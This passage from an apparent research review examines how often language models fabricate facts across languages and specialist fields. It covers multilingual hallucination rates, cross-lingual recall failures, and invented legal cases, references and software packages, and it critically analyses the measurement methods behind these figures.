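$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{P \times H}{R \times N} \times 100\%$$

*H* is the number of tokens the detector flagged and *N* is the total number of tokens. *P* is the detector's precision, the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and *R* is its recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags. If it flags 6,000 of 100,000 tokens with a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%, about 4,800 of the flags are correct. These are 60% of the hallucinated tokens, so the true number is about 8,000, or 8% of all tokens.

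The models' average rates across languages ranged from 7% to 12%. The average rate across models ranged from 5.8% in Sindhi to 16.8% in Hebrew, which has a much larger Wikipedia. Across all 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the language's share of Common Crawl or the number of articles in its Wikipedia.

Answer length doesn't explain the missing trend. The models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, and the longer answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but length and hallucination rate were almost uncorrelated across languages (−0.05). A study that counted errors per answer could therefore look at the same answers and find more fabrication in high-resource languages.

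Differences between models were clearer. Smaller models generally had higher fabrication rates than larger ones, although Gemma 2 was an exception. Models that officially support more languages also had higher rates, with a correlation of 0.88, and the gap between small and large models was widest among them. This may be because a small model must divide its limited storage among more languages. But the correlation's p-value of 0.049 implies that it rests on only about five data points, and model families differ in many other ways.

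### The effect of the detector

The contrast between Hebrew and Sindhi depends heavily on the correction. The last column below shows the uncorrected rates, calculated from the published figures.

| Language | Precision | Recall | Estimated rate | Rate before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sindhi | 82% | 69% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Hebrew | 83% | 33% | 16.8% | 6.7% |

Relative to the length of the text, the detector flagged only about a third more tokens in Hebrew than in Sindhi. The estimated error rate for Hebrew is nearly three times that for Sindhi because the detector missed two thirds of the errors in its Hebrew test, and the formula scales up the count to compensate. This correction is right if the detector misses the same share of errors in real Hebrew answers as in the test.

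That is uncertain because GPT-4 wrote the test passages and planted the errors in them. The researchers also trained the detector on an English collection of planted errors, which they machine-translated into the 30 languages. To check whether planted errors were a fair substitute for human judgements, ul Islam and colleagues paid people to label passages in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Estimates based on the two sets of labels correlated at 0.83 across three models and five languages.

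This correlation is less reassuring than it sounds, because both sets of estimates start from the same count of flagged tokens and would correlate to some extent whatever the labels were. Going by the published precision and recall, using the human labels lowers the German estimates by about a quarter and raises the Turkish ones by more than a tenth. The choice of labels alone therefore raises the Turkish estimates relative to the German ones by almost half, which is more than the uncorrected gap between Hebrew and Sindhi, neither of which has human labels.

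Precision also depends on how many errors a text contains. For example, a detector that caught 70% of false tokens and wrongly flagged 2% of true ones would have 94% precision in a passage where 30% of tokens were false, but only 65% in ordinary answers where 5% were false, because there would be fewer errors to find and more true tokens to flag by mistake. Using the 94% figure to correct the count for the ordinary answers would give an estimated error rate of 7.2% instead of 5%. GPT-4's passages probably contained more errors than ordinary answers, so this could inflate the estimates by different amounts in different languages.

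The 30 languages exclude some of those with the least text, such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil, because GPT-4 wrote them too badly to produce test passages. The lack of correlation was therefore found only among languages that GPT-4 could write reasonably well. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) describes another detector, which uses a model's internal activity. It scores 98% in English and 96% in French on one test with Mistral 7B, but has the most difficulty with Amharic.

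*So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?* (Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma, 2026) tested three models on 50 questions in Armenian, first with a paragraph containing the answer and then without it. A program judged whether each answer agreed with the reference answer, contradicted it or did neither, and the share of contradictions served as the hallucination rate. Automatic checks like this can go badly wrong. Without the paragraph, the measured rate rose from 26% to 32% for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, from 30% to 42% for Gemini 2.5, and from 24% to 56% for HyGPT, a model built for Armenian.

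When people checked the Llama answers given without the paragraph, they found that 11 of the 16 answers the program had marked as contradictions were correct, and 11 that it had accepted were false. In one of the Armenian tests, the program accepted an answer that named weightlifting instead of wrestling as Estonia's most successful Olympic sport. For Gemini with the paragraph, people judged 17 of the marked contradictions to be correct, although the published rate implies there were only 15 contradictions in total. The Armenian rates are therefore too unreliable to compare with rates in other languages, and the study has no English results.

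Das and colleagues conclude that six models hallucinate more in Hindi and Farsi than in Mandarin, but their evidence is weak. They translated everyday English conversations into the three languages and scored the models' replies for shared wording and consistency. In one example, a speaker asks in Hindi how old someone's children are, and GPT-3.5 replies that it would be happy to help, which is irrelevant but not a false statement of fact. Some scores also don't fit the conclusion. On one of the two sets of conversations, GPT-3.5 scored 55 for logical consistency in Hindi and 27 in Mandarin.

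### Questions from different encyclopedias

Because each language's questions came from its own Wikipedia, the Sindhi and Hebrew questions are about different subjects. The long articles in a small Wikipedia like Sindhi's may mostly be about subjects of worldwide interest, which a model can learn about from text in other languages. A larger one like Hebrew's can cover many more local politicians and minor battles. If so, the Sindhi questions were easier, which would hide any harm from the lack of Sindhi text. Ul Islam and colleagues didn't test this.

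Other results show that the choice of subject can have a very large effect. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, wrote 2,147 questions in nine languages. Some were about subjects with articles in many languages, and others were about subjects with an article in only one. They scored models with an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that are correct. With *C* right answers, *W* wrong ones and *D* declined,

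$$F = \frac{2C}{2C+2W+D}$$

so a wrong answer counts twice as heavily as an abstention. GPT-4o averaged 90 on the widely covered subjects and 38 on those found in a single language.

On subjects found in only one language's Wikipedia, GPT-4o did worst in Chinese and Russian, scoring 24 in both, and best in Vietnamese (55) and Serbian (42). This is nearly the reverse of the order that the amount of text in each language would predict, probably because a subject found only in the huge Russian Wikipedia tends to be more obscure than one found only in the Serbian Wikipedia. Training data still matters, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 52 on the same Chinese questions. Each language has only 57 to 127 of these questions, so small differences mean little.

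### Frontier models

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including recent ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 1,064 questions about local history, customs and language. Native speakers wrote the questions in 11 languages from local sources. The researchers found direct evidence in English for the answers to only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so a model can seldom rely on English web pages to answer them.

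The published results give the share of wrong answers only for all languages combined, but they include an F-score for each language. If a model declines almost no questions, its F-score is close to its share of right answers, and it answers nearly all the remaining questions wrongly. The table gives estimates, calculated on this basis, of the percentage of questions answered wrongly by four models that declined fewer than 4% of questions overall.

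| Model | English | Malay | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 30 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 48 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40 | 62 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52 | 74 | 83 |

All four models did worse in Japanese than in Malay, although far more text is available in Japanese. Chen and colleagues explain that the Japanese set has more hard questions about history and belief. So rates in different languages can't be compared directly here either.

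The table does allow a comparison between models, because they all answered the same questions. From English to Malay, the estimated rate rises by 5 points for Gemini and 7 for GPT-5.5, but by more than 20 for the other two. The difficulty of the Malay questions can hardly explain that difference, so the weaker results in Malay must come partly from the models themselves, perhaps from how much Malay text their developers trained them on. With only 82 Malay questions, Gemini's rise could be due to chance.

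A small comparison in French suggests that training data affects accuracy. CroissantLLM, which its developers trained with an emphasis on French, answered 11 of the 84 French questions correctly, while a general Qwen model of the same size answered 3. Other differences between the two models could also explain the gap. Neither model answered most of the questions correctly, and the scores don't separate wrong answers from unanswered questions.

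### Vague and declined answers

A model can have a low fabrication rate in a small language because its answers contain few specific claims. Trivedi and colleagues also asked 99 questions about mpox in Burmese. SeaLLM, a small model for Southeast Asian languages, contradicted the reference answer in 5% of cases when given no examples, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. But 40–50% of SeaLLM's answers were generic. One answer about symptoms, for instance, mentioned fever and skin problems and then advised doing whatever is necessary for one's health. Such answers lower the rate because they count toward the total but not as errors.

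Llama's rate fell from 19% to 6% when the prompt included worked examples. The researchers credit the examples, but those prompts also included an instruction not to guess, which the plain prompt lacked. Testing the two changes separately would show whether the model had learned how to answer or had just become more cautious.

Models can be more cautious in one language than in another when given the same problem. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) reports tests with solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. When a prompt alerted them to unsolvable problems, several multilingual models recognised these about equally often in all three languages. But they also wrongly rejected solvable problems, least often in English and most often in Greek. Two models adapted to a particular language declined more problems in that language, both solvable and unsolvable. It is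 unknown whether the same happens with factual questions. If it does, some models may fabricate less in a small language by refusing questions they could have answered.

Claude Opus 4.7's results on the test by Chen and colleagues may reflect extreme caution in certain languages. Its F-score was 69 in French but only 11 in Chinese, 17 in Thai and 31 in Russian. The researchers treat this as a collapse in cultural knowledge, but a sharp rise in abstention is more likely. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44, 51 and 59 in the same three languages, and it declined 18% of all questions, compared with 39% for the newer model. An F-score of 11 could mean that the model got 11% of the Chinese questions right and the other 89% wrong, or that it got 6% right and declined the rest. Distinguishing these cases would require the share of declined questions in each language.

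## Facts a model knows in one language but not in another

Cross-lingual recall means retrieving in one language a fact that a model learned in another. For example, when recall fails, a model may answer a question correctly in English but falsely in Hindi, even though it understands the Hindi question. By contrast, a model that was generally weak in Hindi would also make mistakes when the answer was in a supplied text, and a model that had never learned the fact would fail in every language.

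### One county seat in five languages

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B for the capital of Irion County, Texas. The model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but it answered Albemarle in Hindi, Harbor Beach in Bengali, and Erie, Pennsylvania, in Urdu. The Urdu answer may come from a confusion of names, since Irion in Urdu script begins with the four letters that spell Erie, and Erie is the seat of Erie County.

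The question comes from mTREx, a set of 7,374 English questions about capitals, countries and official languages. GPT-4o-mini translated them into the other four languages, and about 90% of the translations in a checked sample were correct. The table shows the percentage of the 2,500 questions about capitals that each model got right. The figures for languages other than English are calculated from the published drops in accuracy relative to English.

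| Model | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 57 | 20 | 19 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 66 | 32 | 28 | 28 |
| Mistral 24B | 80 | 60 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86 | 74 | 44 | 37 | 31 |

Llama 3.3 70B scored 42 percentage points higher in English than in Hindi, so for at least 42% of the questions, its English answer passed and its Hindi answer failed. Datta and colleagues count every failed answer as a hallucination, even if the model declined to answer. The prompt asked only for a brief answer, so such cases were probably rare.

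Some of the gap comes from the grading. A program accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer, letter for letter. When a person checked 50 of Llama 3.3 70B's answers about capitals in each language, the program's grades were right for 90% in English and 80–82% in the others. Outside English, its mistakes were mostly rejections of correct answers that were spelled differently. In English, it tended to accept wrong answers, such as one about Houghton County that repeated the word "Houghton", which is also the name of the county seat. If all the mistakes went in these directions, the model's true accuracy would be about 76% in English and 51% in Urdu. The gap between them would shrink from 55 points to 25, and the German deficit would disappear.

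Datta and colleagues tested ways to detect false answers. The best was a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. On Llama 3.3 70B's answers about capitals, it scored about 0.80 in English and 0.71 in Urdu. The researchers emphasise that this 11% drop is much smaller than the 64% drop in the model's accuracy. But random guessing would score 0.5, so the classifier lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing.

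The classifier also needs training examples in the user's language. A version trained only on English answers averaged about 0.52 in Urdu across the four models, barely better than chance. Training on all five languages raised the Urdu average to 0.67. A system could use the classifier's warning to withhold the wrong answer, Erie, but it would need another way to find the right one, Mertzon.

### Measuring the loss

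A model that knows the capital of France in both English and German may have learned the fact separately in each, so correct answers to translated questions, like those in mTREx, don't show that it transferred the fact from one language to the other. To exclude such cases, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as one about Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They wrote 384 questions from these articles and translated each into the other 11 languages, with people checking both steps. The method assumes that a topic with an article in only one language is also rare in the other languages' training text.

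The transfer score is the share of facts known in the source language that survive the change of language:

$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly in both languages}}{\text{questions answered correctly in the source language}}$$

The overall score is the same numerator divided by the total number of questions. The first column of numbers shows how often the model was right in the source language, as implied by the two scores.

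| Model | Right in source language | Right in both (overall) | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 2.8% | 23.5% |

Gemini 2.0 Pro therefore answered correctly in the source language but failed in the target language on about 22% of the test. Neither score distinguishes fabricated answers from refusals to answer, so this loss caused fabrication on at most about 22% of the test.

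Newer models do better. Google Research's *ECLeKTic* page lists an overall score of 52.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) reports a transfer score of 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

A control experiment shows that weak language skills explain little of the loss. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 34.5% overall from memory, but 94.3% when Goldman and colleagues also gave it the relevant passage in the source language. The model could read a German passage and answer a Japanese question about it, so its main difficulty was retrieving the fact from memory. Language skills still matter in harder reading tests. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), all five models scored lower when the evidence wasn't in English. The drop was 0.06 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5, which had the best English score at 0.49.

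The transfer score can also be low without any language barrier. Suppose a model has a 64% chance of answering each question correctly in any language, and each attempt is independent. After a right answer in German, it still has a 64% chance of being right in French, so its transfer score is 64%, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Pro's. Better evidence for a barrier is that the score varies with the pair of languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 100% from German to Indonesian but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese, though each source language has fewer than 30 questions.

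Bajpai and colleagues correct for this by asking each question ten times in each language. They then fit a straight line through zero to the success rates:

$$t = m \times s$$

Here *s* is the success rate on a question in the source language, *t* is the average rate in the other languages, and the slope *m* is the adjusted score. A slope of 1 means no loss. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS had a transfer score of 53.5% with 20 billion weights and 61% with 120 billion, but both had a slope of about 0.82. The larger model scored higher because it was more reliable in the source language.

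Averaged over 20 models, the slope on ECLeKTic was 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between languages that don't. On school mathematics, sharing a script made almost no difference (0.90 and 0.89), which suggests that the barrier affects factual recall more than reasoning.

### Why recall fails

#### Separate storage

A model may store a fact separately for each language, so that learning it in English does little to help the model recall it in Persian. Researchers test this by editing a fact inside a model in one language and checking whether its answers change in the others. *Skill Issue* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that models often stored a fact twice, even when they gave it consistently across languages. Goldman and colleagues caution that the editing methods are still far from perfect.

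Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, changed the training data instead. They trained a small English model further on Persian text. For one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that named the subject of any of 500 test facts, such as Albert Einstein's place of death. The model then chose among five similar answers, such as Princeton and Berlin.

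| Persian training text | Right in Persian, of facts right in English |
|---|---|
| none | 27.5% |
| all sentences naming the subjects deleted | 39.9% |
| complete | 59.7% |

Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text made no difference, so the missing facts caused the drop from 59.7%. The model with no Persian training scores roughly what guessing would achieve. With that score as the baseline, about 17% of the facts transferred from English to Persian without help from Persian text about the subject. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the correct English answers were also lucky guesses.

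Facts also transferred more often when their subject was common in the English text. Facts about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times hardly transferred. When the subject appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, the model got 46% to 51% right in Persian. A model can therefore know a fact about a rare subject in English but fail to give it in another language.

These results are consistent with the model storing facts separately for each language. But it had also never been trained on the subjects' names in Persian script, so it may have been unable to identify who the questions were about. Oji and colleagues restored the names in neutral sentences that gave no relevant facts. Overall accuracy in Persian fell from 32.4% to 28.0%, so adding the names without the facts didn't help. The model had only 572 million weights, and larger models may link languages better.

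#### Conversion into the target language

Other evidence points to a shared store with a faulty exit. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can examine what answer is forming at each one. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) describes a process in which a model first retrieves a fact in English in its middle layers, then translates it in its later ones. This can fail at two points:

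- The model forms the correct English answer but converts it into a wrong one in the target language.
- The model never forms the correct English answer.

*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) compared questions that models answered correctly in both English and another language with questions they answered correctly only in English. It found that the models fail mainly when converting concepts shared across languages into the target language. In these cases, the model gives a false answer even though the right one was present a few layers earlier.

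#### Names in different scripts

A name can also change so much between scripts that the model fails to connect the two forms. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five reasoning models on ECLeKTic and a similar set of local questions. They adjusted for each model's reading ability in the language of the question and for the difficulty of the questions from each source language. After these adjustments, a shared script between the source language and the language of the question raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 to 13 points. Whether the two languages were related, or even the same, made no further measurable difference.

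They then started the models' reasoning with the key name in its original script. The table compares this with a similar opening that left out the name.

| Model | Different script, without name | Different script, with name | Same script, without name | Same script, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.3% | 20.7% | 24.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 26.1% | 28.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 31.2% |

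The name helped most when the scripts differed, but it closed only about an eighth to two fifths of the gap, so names are one of several causes. Part of the script effect may also come from the test itself, because a rare name may have no agreed spelling in another script, which can make a translated question ambiguous.

#### Unstable answers

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) argues that researchers have overlooked a simpler explanation for the gap, that answers vary more in the target language. Suppose a model gives the right year for the founding of an Indian organisation nine times in ten in Hindi but only five times in ten in English, with its wrong answers scattered over many years. The fact is accessible in English, and taking the most common of several answers would usually recover it. If the model instead gave the same wrong year every time, repeating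 the question wouldn't help. When a test asks each question only once, a wrong answer could come from either case.

### When to ask in English

Models sometimes answer more accurately in another language than in English. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a model correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but consistently failed in English and Swahili.

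A model can know a fact in one language but not in another because its training text mentions the subject far more often in the first. In Oji and colleagues' test, the typical Persian-related subject appeared 284 times in the English training text and about 40,000 times in the Persian text. After the researchers deleted the Persian sentences about these subjects, the model got 21% of the Persian-related facts right in English, about chance level with five options, compared with 61% of general facts.

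A Hindi speaker who wants to know the seat of a Texas county should therefore ask in English, while an English speaker asking about a Persian poet may do better in Persian. The translated question has to get the names right. During the preparation of mTREx, some translation systems turned the company name Future Shop into Hindi words meaning "shop of the future", and a model can't recall facts about the company from that name.

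Telling a model which language to draw on also helps. Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall score on ECLeKTic rose only from 34.5% to 35.3% with a general suggestion to use its knowledge in other languages. Naming the source language raised the score to 41.4%, and adding the original article's title raised it to 47.4%. Users often don't know which language a fact is best documented in, but a model may be able to work it out. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) tested a method in which the model reasons about a fact's origin and then routes the question through another language. The method brought gains of 15% on ECLeKTic and 16% on another test, compared with 6% and 7% for reasoning in the language of the question.

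The language of the question matters less when a model has documents to read, unless the documents disagree. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. When only the non-English article contained the answer, GPT-5.5 and the other large models found it about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three open models with 8 billion weights did 12 to 18 points worse when asked in English. When the researchers altered the English article to contradict the non-English one, models strongly tended to follow the article in the language of the question, so asking in English led them to the planted error.

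### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models know more facts, but they don't transfer a much larger share of them across languages. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion weights, then by only about 7 points over the next fivefold increase in size. A larger model can even have more facts that it knows in one language and misses in another. For example, a model that knows 30% of a test's answers in the source language and transfers 60% of them fails to transfer 12% of the test's answers, while a larger model that knows 60% and transfers 65% of them fails to transfer 21%.

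Reasoning before answering helps more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's transfer score from 44.9% to 66.0%. Bajpai and colleagues found that the adjusted score rose too, so the gain doesn't come only from greater reliability in the source language. On most tests the models wrote 15–20% more reasoning when the question was in a target language, though they didn't visibly translate whole questions into English. Even so, across the 20 models, newer ones showed no clear improvement on ECLeKTic over older ones with the same source-language accuracy, though they did on mathematics and academic questions.

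Reasoning in English doesn't remove the barrier. The five models that Bandarkar and colleagues tested almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question, and still did worse across scripts. If a model misidentifies a name at the start, the rest of its reasoning may be about the wrong subject. The researchers fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about what a name might have been in its original script, but Qwen3 30B's accuracy on ECLeKTic rose only from 18.1% to 18.9%.

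## Specialist fields and several risk factors at once

Questions about law, medicine or programming often involve several risk factors at once. A lawyer who asks a model for precedents on a narrow point needs a detailed answer, with exact names and citations, about cases that few people write about. If the model fabricates more than usual, the cause could be something peculiar to law, such as its vocabulary or style of reasoning. But it could also be the rare facts, the exact identifiers or the demand for detail, which can cause errors in any field.

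### Legal questions

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 published cases from each level of the US federal courts: the district courts (where most federal cases begin), the appeals courts and the Supreme Court. They asked four models 14 kinds of question about these cases, in more than 800,000 queries. On questions with a recorded answer, such as who wrote the opinion, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These percentages are of all such questions, including the few that the models declined to answer. Newer models have replaced all four, so the differences between kinds of case are now more informative than the rates.

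The models fabricated least about Supreme Court cases and most about district court cases. This is consistent with an effect of obscurity, but the chance of a lucky guess also differs between courts. One question gave a case's citation, which reveals the level of the court, and asked which court had decided it. There is one Supreme Court, 13 federal appeals courts and 94 district courts, so a random guess among the courts at the right level would be correct every time for the Supreme Court, about 8% of the time for the appeals courts and about 1% for the district courts.

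Comparing Supreme Court cases with each other avoids this problem. Dahl and colleagues measured a case's prominence by its position in the network of citations between cases. False answers became rarer as prominence rose, and for three of the four models the drop was sharpest above the 90th percentile. Contrary to this pattern, the appeals court on which the models did worst was the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

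The need to recall exact identifiers can't explain all of the errors, because the models also did badly when asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision, which takes one word to answer. When asked whether two cases agreed, they were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers had no answer key for the hardest questions, so they asked each one twice, with some randomness, and had GPT-4 look for contradictions, since two contradictory answers can't both be true. By this measure, at least 63% of the questions about a case's central holding, the legal principle it established, led to a false answer. In a similar test on general questions, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself about 14% of the time. Obscurity could explain this gap as well as the subject of law could, because most of the sampled cases are little known.

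Badhe and colleagues note that models can do well on standardised bar exam questions yet fabricate when asked about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts or seldom-cited cases. This contrast within law favours rarity as the explanation, because the bar exam tests rules that many textbooks repeat. In tests by Dahl and colleagues, the models' confidence was also a poorer guide to accuracy on lower-court cases, so people with local legal problems would have less warning of a false answer.

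### Invented references

A scholarly reference combines names, a title, several numbers and often a DOI, a code that links to one publication. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short papers on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

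In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) compared topics within a single field. They had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three disorders, with at least 20 references each. Major depressive disorder is widely known and heavily studied, binge eating disorder is less so, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance, is the least studied. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered only digital treatments. The researchers then searched for every reference by hand. The table shows how many did not exist.

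| Disorder | General review | Specialised review |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

Across both kinds of review, GPT-4o made up 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. All three topics belong to the same field, so the field can't explain the difference. The overall fabrication rate was higher in specialised reviews than in the other kind (24% against 17%), but that difference could be due to chance. The only review with fewer than the required 20 references was the specialised one on body dysmorphic disorder, the topic with the fewest real studies. Listing fewer references may have kept the fabrication rate down in that review.

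In the references that did exist, exact identifiers were wrong more often than the year or the authors. Of the real references that gave a DOI, 38% had the wrong one, whereas 23% of real references had the wrong year and 15% had an error in the list of authors. These figures largely describe the same works, so the obscurity of the topic can't explain the gap. The figure for authors is artificially low because Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real only if its title and authors closely matched a publication, but this rule doesn't lower the figures for years and DOIs in the same way. A working DOI doesn't prove that a reference exists, since 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to invented references led to real but unrelated articles.

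Linardon and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of fields, in which GPT-3.5 made up 27% of its references in the natural sciences and 23% in the humanities. The rate of false DOIs differed much more, at 62% in the natural sciences and 89% in the humanities. The size of the difference between fields therefore depends on whether a study counts invented works or false identifiers.

### Invented software packages

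A software package is reusable code that programmers publish in a public registry under a unique name. A model that writes a program using a package has to get the name exactly right, and researchers can check the name automatically. Invented names are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish malware under one and wait for someone to install it.

In 2024, Spracklen and others found that 5.2% of the software packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model among them, had a rate of 4.8%.

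The models' ranking depends on the denominator. Invented packages made up 5.0% of the packages GPT-5.4-mini named, the highest rate of the five models, but appeared in 2.2% of all its answers, the lowest rate, because it refused or gave no usable code for 32% of the prompts. Of its answers with usable code, about 3.1% contained an invented package, which puts it in the middle of the five.

#### Rates by programming language

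Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to recommend packages in four programming languages. In one experiment the models answered from memory, and in another they also received suggestions from the package registry. The table shows the percentage of named packages that did not exist, averaged across the eight models using the published results.

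| Language | From memory | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22% | 11% |
| JavaScript | 23% | 36% |
| Ruby | 35% | 12% |
| Rust | 38% | 13% |

When the models worked from memory, they did worse in Ruby and Rust, which have smaller registries, than in Python and JavaScript. Giving them suggestions nearly closed the gap between Python and those two languages, so most of the gap probably came from the models lacking information about which names were real. The suggestions made results worse in JavaScript, and Djire and colleagues suspect a fault in how they indexed or searched its registry.

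Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, offer two explanations for such differences. Models may have seen less code in Rust than in JavaScript or Python. Registry size could also matter, because a made-up name is more likely to match a real package in a larger registry. In January 2025, JavaScript's main registry had 3.4 million packages, Python's had 605,000 and Rust's had 170,000. A model could invent names equally often in all three languages and still appear most reliable in JavaScript, because the count would miss invented names that happened to belong to real packages that do something else.

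Neither explanation accounts for the newest results. In 2024, models invented more packages in JavaScript than in Python, but all five models that Churilov tested invented more in Python, at rates of 4.4% to 6.0%, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% in JavaScript. He suggests that Python's naming rules are harder to learn, partly because a package's name in the registry can differ from its name in code. For example, programmers install "opencv-python" but import it as "cv2".

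Such mismatches can also mislead the researchers. Churilov's earlier versions counted correct names like these as invented, and fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Djire and colleagues found a similar problem with modules that come with the language and so don't appear in the registry. Counting these as invented adds 7.6 points to the Python rate but only 2.2 to the Ruby rate, which shrinks the measured gap from 13.5 points to 8.1.

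#### Conflicting results for Rust

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found that 22% of the Rust packages in code from six models did not exist, with rates from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27% for Claude 4 Opus. Size made no difference in the Qwen2.5-Coder family, where the models with 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights both had rates of about 20%. But Djire and colleagues found that the larger model in each of three families had a lower rate in Rust.

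The way Zheng and colleagues extracted names probably explains much of this conflict. About 45% of their "hallucinated" packages are real parts of Rust's standard library that the code referred to incorrectly. Five of the ten most frequent names are real Rust types with a stray "t" in front, such as "thashset" for HashSet, apparently because the extraction program misread tab characters. Such errors wouldn't depend on a model's size, and giving the model a list of real packages wouldn't prevent them. Indeed, suggestions from the registry changed the rate by less than two points in each of the three models tested this way.

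### Medical questions

Badhe and colleagues report that models do well on common medical conditions, but that in one test open models missed about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt described the relevant signs. A missed diagnosis isn't necessarily a fabrication, since the model may have named no disease. Extra training on medical text doesn't reliably reduce fabrication. Of the two medical models in PhantomBench, one fabricated less than its general counterpart and the other fabricated more.

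Trivedi and colleagues asked models 99 questions about mpox in Burmese, combining a specialist field with a low-resource language. The study has no English version of these questions and no general questions in Burmese, so it can't separate the effects of the two factors. The nearest comparison is with its general questions in Armenian. Answering from memory, both Gemini 2.5 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model contradicted the reference answer about four times as often on the Armenian questions as on the mpox ones.

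The two sets differ in language and in the kind of answer they require, and the program that checked the Armenian answers was often wrong, so this result does not establish that medical questions are safer than general ones. To isolate the effect of medicine, researchers would need medical and general questions of similar difficulty, each asked in both English and Burmese. Comparing these four groups would also show what happens when the two risk factors occur together.

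### How to combine risks

Suppose that a model gives false answers to 10% of ordinary questions in English. The rate is 30% for obscure subjects in English and 20% for ordinary questions in a low-resource language. These figures are invented. There are several ways to predict the rate for obscure subjects in the low-resource language:

| Assumption | Calculation | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| The increases add | 10% + 20 points + 10 points | 40% |
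| The odds multiply | 1/9 × 27/7 × 9/4 = 27/28 | 49% |
| The rates multiply | 10% × 3 × 2 | 60% |

Odds are the chance that an answer is false divided by the chance that it isn't, so a rate of 10% means odds of 1/9. Obscurity raises the odds to 3/7, which is 27/7 times as high, and the low-resource language raises them to 1/4, which is 9/4 times as high. Multiplying 1/9 by both ratios gives odds of 27/28 when both factors are present, or a rate of about 49%. Statisticians often prefer odds because the other two methods can predict impossible rates. For example, if the two factors separately raised the rate from 10% to 60% and 70%, adding the increases would give 120%.

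A measured rate of 45% would be higher than the additive prediction but lower than the 49% predicted from odds. It would therefore show that the factors reinforce each other on the additive scale, but not on the odds scale.

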